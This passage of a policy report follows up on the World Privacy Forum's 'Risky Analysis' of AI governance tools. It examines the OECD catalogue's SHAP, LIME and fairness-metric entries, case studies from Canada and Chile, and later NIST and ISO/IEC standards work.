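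That software entry also has a case study from Nvidia on explaining credit-risk models, dated 11 September 2023. It appears to be the same one that Kaye and Dixon criticised in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, produced the portfolio with techUK, a trade association that counts Nvidia as a member. The UK version describes using "accelerated computing" to run SHAP on a large scale. Nvidia sells the chips for this, and faster chips shorten the calculation but don't make the scores easier to interpret. The OECD's copy doesn't show whether the UK has since changed its version. The centre had said from the start that including a case study did not mean the government endorsed it.

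The entries connected with the four-fifths rule have the same gap. In December 2025 the OECD's page for IBM AI Fairness 360 presented the toolkit as suitable for finance, personnel management, healthcare and education. Three of those four fields are outside hiring, and the page didn't mention the rule. The OECD's *Aequitas* page, from the same month, described Aequitas as "intuitive and easy to use" and didn't mention the rule either.

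Searching for the original 15 entries misses others that use the same methods. The OECD's *Shapash* entry, also from December 2025, covers a software library that runs SHAP or LIME and turns the results into reports for auditors. The library also measures how stable an explanation is, which addresses one of the complaints about LIME. The OECD's *mlr* entry, from May 2026, is named after a general machine-learning package for the programming language R, but its entire description is "Lime: Explaining the predictions of any machine learning classifier", which seems to have been attached to the wrong tool.

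### The SHAP entries against the ten-part form

The table below compares Kaye and Dixon's adapted form with the catalogue's two SHAP entries from early 2026, one for the metric and one for the software. The scoring is lenient because an entry gets credit if the catalogue provides a field for the information, regardless of what anyone entered there. A "no" means neither the description nor a visible field covers the subject.

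| Section | What the catalogue provides | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Name, description and developer, but no context of use | Partly |
| Technical specifications | Life-cycle stage and programming language | Yes |
| Target audience | Target users | Yes |
| Usability and accessibility | Nothing on how hard SHAP is to use | No |
| Trustworthiness metrics | Risk-management stage, but nothing on privacy or security | Partly |
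| Performance and effectiveness | Popularity counts and one case study, but no evidence of validity or reliability | Partly |
| Update and maintenance | Nothing on updates to the method or support for users | No |
| Cost and licensing | Licence, but not the cost of testing | Partly |
| Data policy | Nothing | No |
| Transparency and conflict of interest | Nothing on funding or affiliations | No |

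The catalogue does best on facts that the OECD had planned to collect in 2021, and worst on the subjects that Kaye and Dixon added. The most serious gap is evidence of validity, because the catalogue gives popularity counts instead. A user who sees 18,717 citations may assume that researchers have approved the method, but some of those citations will be from papers that criticise it. A sentence on how to read the scores would be more useful than the citation count.

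### Vetting, removal and automated intake

The OECD describes its checks on catalogue submissions in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In April 2026, its *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI* stated that the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". The same text appeared in July above an OECD disclaimer that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed".

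In 2021, the OECD planned for staff to check the description of a tool but not the tool itself. However, its *Information Transparency Disclosures*, in a copy from February 2026, says that the OECD and its partners "do not independently verify" the accuracy, completeness or validity of information from third parties, so staff do not check even the descriptions for accuracy. They may still read submissions and remove obvious advertising, but that is a much weaker check than most people would expect from the word "vets". The mismatched LIME description and the duplicated counts suggest that even simple errors get through.

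The distinction matters because companies advertise their listings. Holistic AI, which sells auditing software and services, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and called them "approved tools". Kaye and Dixon had no evidence that people mistake a listing for approval. The announcement provides some, but it comes from a seller with a reason to make the claim and doesn't show that any customer believed it.

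The catalogue also keeps the OECD's earlier rule of removing entries that go two years without an update. Both this rule and the promise of vetting predate the report, since Kaye and Dixon quoted them from the catalogue's 2023 FAQ. In their notes, they date the pages for AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas to February 2022, and both pages were still up in December 2025. Either someone had updated them or the OECD had not applied its rule. The rule would not remove a method as popular as SHAP anyway, because someone will always keep its entry up to date.

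Popularity also helps a tool get into the catalogue. The OECD uses software to collect AI projects from GitHub and adds those with the most stars and forks. It sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile in one passage of the FAQ and at the 90th in another, which would admit about ten times as many projects. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the tool's purpose, its target users and the AI principle it serves, and the OECD says a later review ensures the data's quality. For metrics, the OECD takes research papers from the Papers with Code database and again uses ChatGPT for some of the labels.

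This approach lets a small staff cover a large field, but stars and forks measure how many developers have noticed a project, not whether it works. SHAP and LIME would easily pass this filter. Selecting tools this way repeats, on a larger scale, the reasoning of the data scientists in Kaur's survey who trusted tools because they were popular. The 2023 FAQ passage that Kaye and Dixon quoted doesn't mention automated intake or ChatGPT, so both may have been added later. But Kaye and Dixon quoted only one paragraph, and the rest of the FAQ may have mentioned them.

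The reporting route that Perset described is not visible on the catalogue's pages from early 2026. Each entry has a link for modifying it, and users can submit case studies about a tool. The OECD's *Contribute your tools and metrics to our catalogue* invited people to submit tools, metrics and experiences as of March 2026, and had a general "Get in touch" link for questions. A critic could use any of these, but none is presented as a way to report faults, and none would show later readers that somebody had reported one.

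### What the OECD has added

The clearest dated addition to the OECD catalogue came in September 2024. In *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, which the OECD's *Paul Khullar* page dates to 9 September, Khullar announced that the hub was adding AI standards from its database. He worked at the hub as a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and his stated reason was that standards encourage international cooperation. Kaye and Dixon had wanted closer links between governance tools and standards, and this was a step in that direction. But they wanted standards for testing the tools in the catalogue, whereas the hub's standards were added as further items for users to browse.

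The catalogue kept growing in 2026. A copy of the OECD's listing with uploads up to 27 August shows 20 entries, eight of them uploaded on 3 June. Some would interest Kaye and Dixon, such as a toolkit that links test results to NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. Others would not meet their definition of a governance tool, including Amazon's AI model Nova Premier and a system for detecting unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

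A few entries do state limits. In April 2026 the OECD listed a checklist with the warning that completing it "will not guarantee fairness". A March 2026 entry summarises research that found tools for auditing recruitment software "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with UK equality law. The tools' own authors seem to have written both passages, and neither passage credits Kaye and Dixon. The recruitment entry makes almost the same point as their criticism of the four-fifths rule, but the catalogue's pages for AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas don't refer to it.

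## Follow-up studies and the case put to NIST and standards bodies

Kaye and Dixon called *Risky Analysis* a living document, but they do not appear to have revised it. The report's web page was still dated December 2023 in May 2025, and the World Privacy Forum cited the December 2023 edition in a letter to the US government in March 2025. Kaye and Dixon instead interviewed people who work with the tools and made a series of submissions to US agencies.

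### Canada's impact assessment

The first follow-up, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), was about the scored questionnaire for automated systems in Canada's federal institutions. For it, Kaye spoke in March 2024 to Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who oversee the questionnaire at the Treasury Board Secretariat. She also spoke to William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who reads the published results.

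By August 2024, just over five years after the questionnaire became compulsory, agencies had published 22 assessments. Nearly half were for systems at the immigration department. The rest included a Transport Canada program that screens air cargo for explosives and a Veterans Affairs system that supports decisions on disability benefits.

Deshaies told Kaye that the assessments had improved but were still uneven. IT departments had often completed the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff may be poorly equipped to judge human rights effects or legal questions. The questionnaire is the same whoever completes it, but he and Hall found that quality rose when agencies brought in lawyers and subject specialists. Agencies do not have to consult his team, though he thought those that did produced stronger assessments.

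The Treasury Board had also changed the questionnaire. It added questions about personal and de-identified data, and set each question's points according to its importance relative to the others. A 2023 update required agencies to consider effects on particular groups, using a federal method called Gender-Based Analysis Plus that covers sex, gender, age, disability, ethnicity, income and other factors. These changes make old and new scores hard to compare. The World Privacy Forum's report could not have prompted them, because it was published afterward, in mid-December 2023.

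Tao cared more about what the government disclosed with the score than about the score itself. The immigration department had published its gender-based analysis of a tool for sorting applications to an international youth work program. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success, and Tao called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department categorised applicants.

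Kaye did not test whether the scores are accurate, for instance by checking whether systems rated high risk later caused more complaints or successful appeals than those rated low. In her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *AI Governance on the Ground* (2025), she wrote that it would take "a more robust assessment" to establish whether the questionnaire and its scoring work as intended.

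The Canadian government has kept working on the process. In *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the Treasury Board Secretariat listed revisions under 13 headings, from project details to privacy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) also issued a guide for departments that commission peer reviews of automated systems. The guide is meant to make these reviews more consistent, but the reviewers examine the department's system rather than the questionnaire. The Treasury Board also runs its own reviews. It had already considered quality assurance, peer review and changes to the questionnaire in its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so the later revisions can be explained without outside influence.

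### Price against fairness at a Chilean agency

The Chilean case is more detailed because Kaye spoke to someone who had used the tool to buy AI. SUSESO, the social security and medical insurance agency, hears appeals over medical leave. About 80 people there handled about 200,000 claims in a year, and about 20,000 were pending when Kaye did her interviews in August and October 2024. Most claimants have low incomes, and a refusal can leave them without wages while they are ill.

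*When Purchasing AI* (Kaye, 2024) describes two SUSESO projects with contracts from 2023. In one, a vendor was building a model to speed up medical leave claims, using gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. The other was an audit of an existing model for occupational mental health claims, such as depression after harassment at work. For both, the agency had to use the bidding template that Chile's procurement directorate, ChileCompra, introduced in December 2022.

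Rodrigo Moya, who managed the projects, complained that the template was "rigid" and gave too much weight to price and competition. He would have preferred more weight for a vendor's experience with data protection, bias and explainability. Kaye doesn't give the actual weights, but a hypothetical example shows how they can change the winner. Suppose price counts for 60 points out of 100 and responsible-AI skills for 40. The cheapest bidder gets full marks for price, and the others lose points in proportion. Vendor A bids 100 million pesos and earns 20 of the 40 points for skills. Vendor B bids 150 million and earns 36. A wins by 80 points to 76. If the agency swaps the weights, B wins by about 81 to 70.

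Neither set of weights is simply correct. An agency with 20,000 people waiting has good reason to care about cost, and scoring bids on price makes it harder to favour a friend's company than scoring them on an official's opinion of a vendor's skills. But whoever sets the weights decides how much money a better check for bias is worth, and ChileCompra had largely made that decision before SUSESO saw any bids.

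Moya was happier with the template's minimum requirements. Every supplier, whatever its price, had to analyse its model's effects and document the results. He told Kaye that this had pushed suppliers to take the subject seriously, helped him explain its importance to colleagues in finance, and made him spend time on it that he might not otherwise have spent. The World Privacy Forum later devoted a podcast episode to him, *Why Rodrigo Moya Changed His Mind about Chile's AI Governance Tool*.

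The requirements led to a problem, according to Moya, because people who want to fully automate decisions can use a good fairness result to argue for removing the human. He thought a model should only support a person who makes the decision, because a low average risk of error can hide serious harm to a few claimants. The template had no guidance on how staff and models should share the work.

*Risky Analysis* counted the Chilean template among its seven faulty tools because the template suggested LIME. Kaye's account of SUSESO doesn't mention LIME, but it lists the Disparate Impact Ratio among the metrics that evaluators applied to the two models. This ratio, one group's rate divided by another's, is the calculation behind the four-fifths rule. Kaye doesn't pursue this detail or report whether anyone used 0.8 as the pass mark.

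Evaluators also used the Statistical Parity Difference, which subtracts one rate from the other. The ratio can vary widely depending on whether approvals or refusals are counted. If a model approves 90% of claims from one group and 75% from another, the ratio is 0.83, which would pass the US guideline. The refusal rates are 10% and 25%, however, so the second group is refused two and a half times as often. The difference is 15 percentage points in both cases. Neither metric accounts for which claims deserved approval.

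The independence of the evaluations is also in question. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, helped SUSESO with them, using its own transparency and bias tools. Its staff also joined weekly meetings about the medical leave model and advised on the choice of training variables. Such help benefits an agency short of expertise, but it meant that GobLab was partly checking its own advice with tools it had made. Kaye and Dixon's proposed conflict-of-interest notice would have disclosed this.

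ChileCompra withdrew the template in December 2023, along with its other procurement templates, to adapt them to a new procurement law. The withdrawal was not a response to *Risky Analysis*, which was published around the same time. Also in December, ChileCompra issued similar but non-binding guidance. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), ChileCompra was still working with GobLab, most recently on ethical considerations for SUSESO's tenders. The article refers readers to the World Privacy Forum for the project's lessons, so at least one group concerned with public purchasing has found the follow-up useful.

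### The three-country paper and AI Verify

Kaye combined the two cases with one from Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper for the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness. She presented it at the workshop, held in Eindhoven from 30 June to 2 July 2025. In the abstract she identifies three areas for improvement across the countries: how people apply and interpret the metrics, how agencies put the tools into practice, and what interests and motives users have.

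Kaye's main conclusion modifies the 2023 argument. She still wants publishers to assess tools before releasing them, but adds that people may sometimes have to use a tool in context before anyone can see its shortcomings. The Chilean case supports her. A reviewer with the template and a list of criticised methods would have found LIME, but would probably have missed the use of fairness scores to argue for full automation. The drawback is that such faults are discovered only after they have affected the first users and the claimants whose cases they decide.

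The two 2024 studies rest on conversations and documents. This is weaker evidence than having "observed actual use" of the tools, which is how the World Privacy Forum describes the work in its podcast introduction, *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile*. In Canada, Kaye spoke to two officials responsible for the questionnaire and one lawyer who reads the results, but does not report interviewing anyone who had filled one in. Moya is a better source because he criticised a tool he had to use, though he was also describing his own projects. His evidence can't show whether the template led to fairer treatment of claimants, because there was no comparison agency that bought a similar model without it. Three countries are also too few to show how common such problems are.

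Singapore's AI Verify, the testing software that *Risky Analysis* criticised for including SHAP and AI Fairness 360, has probably kept SHAP. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, said in a page copied in June 2026 that AI Verify generates explanations "using SHAP and feature importance algorithms". It is unclear whether the software still includes AI Fairness 360. An undated article on the legal blog Data Protection Report lists it among the toolkit's packages, together with Microsoft's Fairlearn, but the consultancy mentions fairness metrics such as statistical parity and equal opportunity without naming the package that calculates them.

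The design of AI Verify makes the choice of metric more important. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains that the software sets no ethical standards and lets companies demonstrate the claims they make about their own systems. A misleading metric would therefore make the demonstration misleading. IBM, which developed AI Fairness 360, also had reservations after trying an early version of AI Verify on credit risk. In a case study from the AI Verify Foundation, IBM called the science of such testing "nascent" and said robustness, explainability and fairness needed more international work. This is close to Kaye and Dixon's position, even though IBM had good reason to defend the tools.

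### The submissions to US agencies

The World Privacy Forum had begun lobbying on AI before the report came out. Its list of activities, *AI Governance*, includes December 2023 comments to the White House budget office on federal agencies' use of AI. The list also includes later comments on privacy impact assessments, in which the Forum recommended automated governance tools.

The most direct use of *Risky Analysis* was in a submission to NIST. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, had given NIST several tasks on AI safety, and on 21 December, six days after the report's publication, NIST asked for public comments on them. In its reply, the World Privacy Forum asked NIST to provide testing environments for governance tools, help develop standards by consensus, and write guidelines for evaluating the tools throughout their use. It called the testing environments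 the most important first step and attached its index of tools.

The submission reproduced the report's section on SHAP and LIME but left out the four-fifths rule for lack of space. It also repeated the report's mistaken count of six tools from national governments, so the error is now part of a federal agency's public record.

In May 2024 the World Privacy Forum (2024) announced that it had joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, with Dixon as its principal investigator. NIST had set up the consortium of companies, universities and civil society organisations to work on guidelines and measurement. Membership gave the Forum a way to put its case to NIST, but more than 200 organisations had the same access. In the announcement, Dixon spoke of privacy and data governance but did not mention testing governance tools.

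On 14 March 2025 the World Privacy Forum (2025) sent comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It asked the government to fully fund the consortium, noting that the consortium had been absent from discussions at the Paris AI summit in February, where other countries' safety institutes featured prominently. It also asked for research into governance tools and for a "trustworthy metrology" of them, meaning a science of measuring how well they work. Testers would need shared methods and evidence so that one laboratory could check another's results.

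The five-page letter did not mention SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule. In 2023 Kaye and Dixon had stressed that governance tools were already in wide use, but now the World Privacy Forum emphasized that many more good ones were needed. It added the example of software that monitors AI-enabled medical devices for noise or a poor fit between algorithm and patient data. If that software fails, a device can malfunction without anyone noticing, which is a stronger argument for testing than a badly chosen fairness score in a guidance document.

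The letter was one of about 755 that organisations submitted, among more than 10,000 comments, according to the IAPP's *AI in every home*. The IAPP found that the final plan clearly reflected a few major trends in the organisations' comments, while other recommendations seemed to come mainly from the administration's priorities. With so many letters, agreement between the plan and any one of them is very weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

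### What happened to the order, the institute and the consortium

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the first submission within about a year of its filing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remains part of NIST.

The consortium lasted longer. When the Biden administration launched it in February 2024, NIST placed it under the institute and had it help carry out the order. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, cited a Trump order and the AI Action Plan as its mandate, and expanded its purpose to include innovation and the adoption of US technology. One of its six task groups will look for gaps and open questions in AI evaluation methods, and another will write templates for documenting data sets, models, systems and the tests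 run on them.

A template for documenting a test could meet part of Kaye and Dixon's request for labels if it records what the test was designed for and how far it has been validated. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, old members each had to sign an amended agreement to join the new arrangement, and NIST expected work to "resume in earnest in August 2026". The World Privacy Forum's membership from 2024 therefore doesn't show that it has taken part since.

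The amended agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a standard paragraph. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance. A member that had persuaded NIST to test governance tools could not freely say so, so NIST's own publications are the main place to look for any such influence.

### What NIST has published since

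Dixon said in 2023 that NIST wanted to do the work the report proposed. The closest statement from NIST itself is in an undated draft on measuring AI, which lists an objective to "theoretically & empirically analyze metrics and measurement methods" for particular properties of AI. That would certainly cover a study of SHAP or the four-fifths rule, but the aim is general, and NIST attributes it to its statutory duties, not to an outside request.

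The later publication closest to the report's concerns is NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A "zero draft" is a text that NIST prepares with public comments and then hands to a standards body as a starting point. NIST plans to define validity and reliability as properties of an evaluation method, and to explain when each kind of evaluation is suitable. It also separates two questions that are easily confused:

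- **Verification** asks whether a product meets its specification.
- **Validation** asks whether it meets the needs of a particular use, so the evaluator has to know who will use it and for what.

A hiring program that calculates selection ratios correctly would pass verification, but could fail validation at a bank that used it for loans. A tester could use this distinction to state precisely Kaye and Dixon's objection to out-of-context metrics. But NIST applies the distinction to AI systems. It says the standard will not prescribe particular methods because the field is changing too quickly, so the standard would not specify whether a bank should use SHAP.

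In July 2026 NIST still had only an outline of the testing standard. It had released a full draft of a second text, on public documentation for models and data sets, with comments due by 16 September. In an earlier outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), NIST had asked how to include information about testing in the documentation templates. These templates would resemble the labels in *Risky Analysis*, but would be attached to the model rather than to the tool that checks it.

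Two other drafts are about how to carry out evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026, covers how to make tests of language models valid, transparent and reproducible. Kaye and Dixon criticised LIME partly over reproducibility, but the draft deals with benchmarks, sets of tasks on which a model receives a score, and not explanations of single decisions. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which followed in August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own goals. The name combines "decathlon" with NIST's abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts its system through several "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on the qualities it cares about. NIST's aim is to assess the system, not these tools.

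A search found no citation of *Risky Analysis* in any of this NIST material, and no NIST programme for testing governance tools as a class. The drafts share some vocabulary with the report, such as NIST's "AI evaluation ecosystem" and Kaye and Dixon's "evaluation environment". Both also discuss validity, reliability and documentation, but these were standard subjects in measurement long before 2023, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. NIST has said it may acknowledge significant contributions in the final version of its documentation draft, which could provide better evidence.

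### The route to ISO and IEC

NIST's testing draft is meant to become an international standard. NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the AI work of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). That committee may propose it to the international subcommittee, SC 42, which could reject it. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than an ordinary contributor. Anything the World Privacy Forum got into the draft would have to survive each of these stages.

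ISO and IEC have also published relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, appeared in December 2023, the same month as *Risky Analysis*, so the report cannot have shaped it. Like ISO 9001, it sets requirements for an organisation's management system. ISO/IEC 42006 followed in 2025 and sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. It comes closer to overseeing those who do the checking, but it covers certification firms, and a competent firm could still certify a company that relies on a poor fairness metric. A search found no link between *Risky Analysis* and either standard, though ISO sells the full texts, which makes their references harder to check than NIST's.
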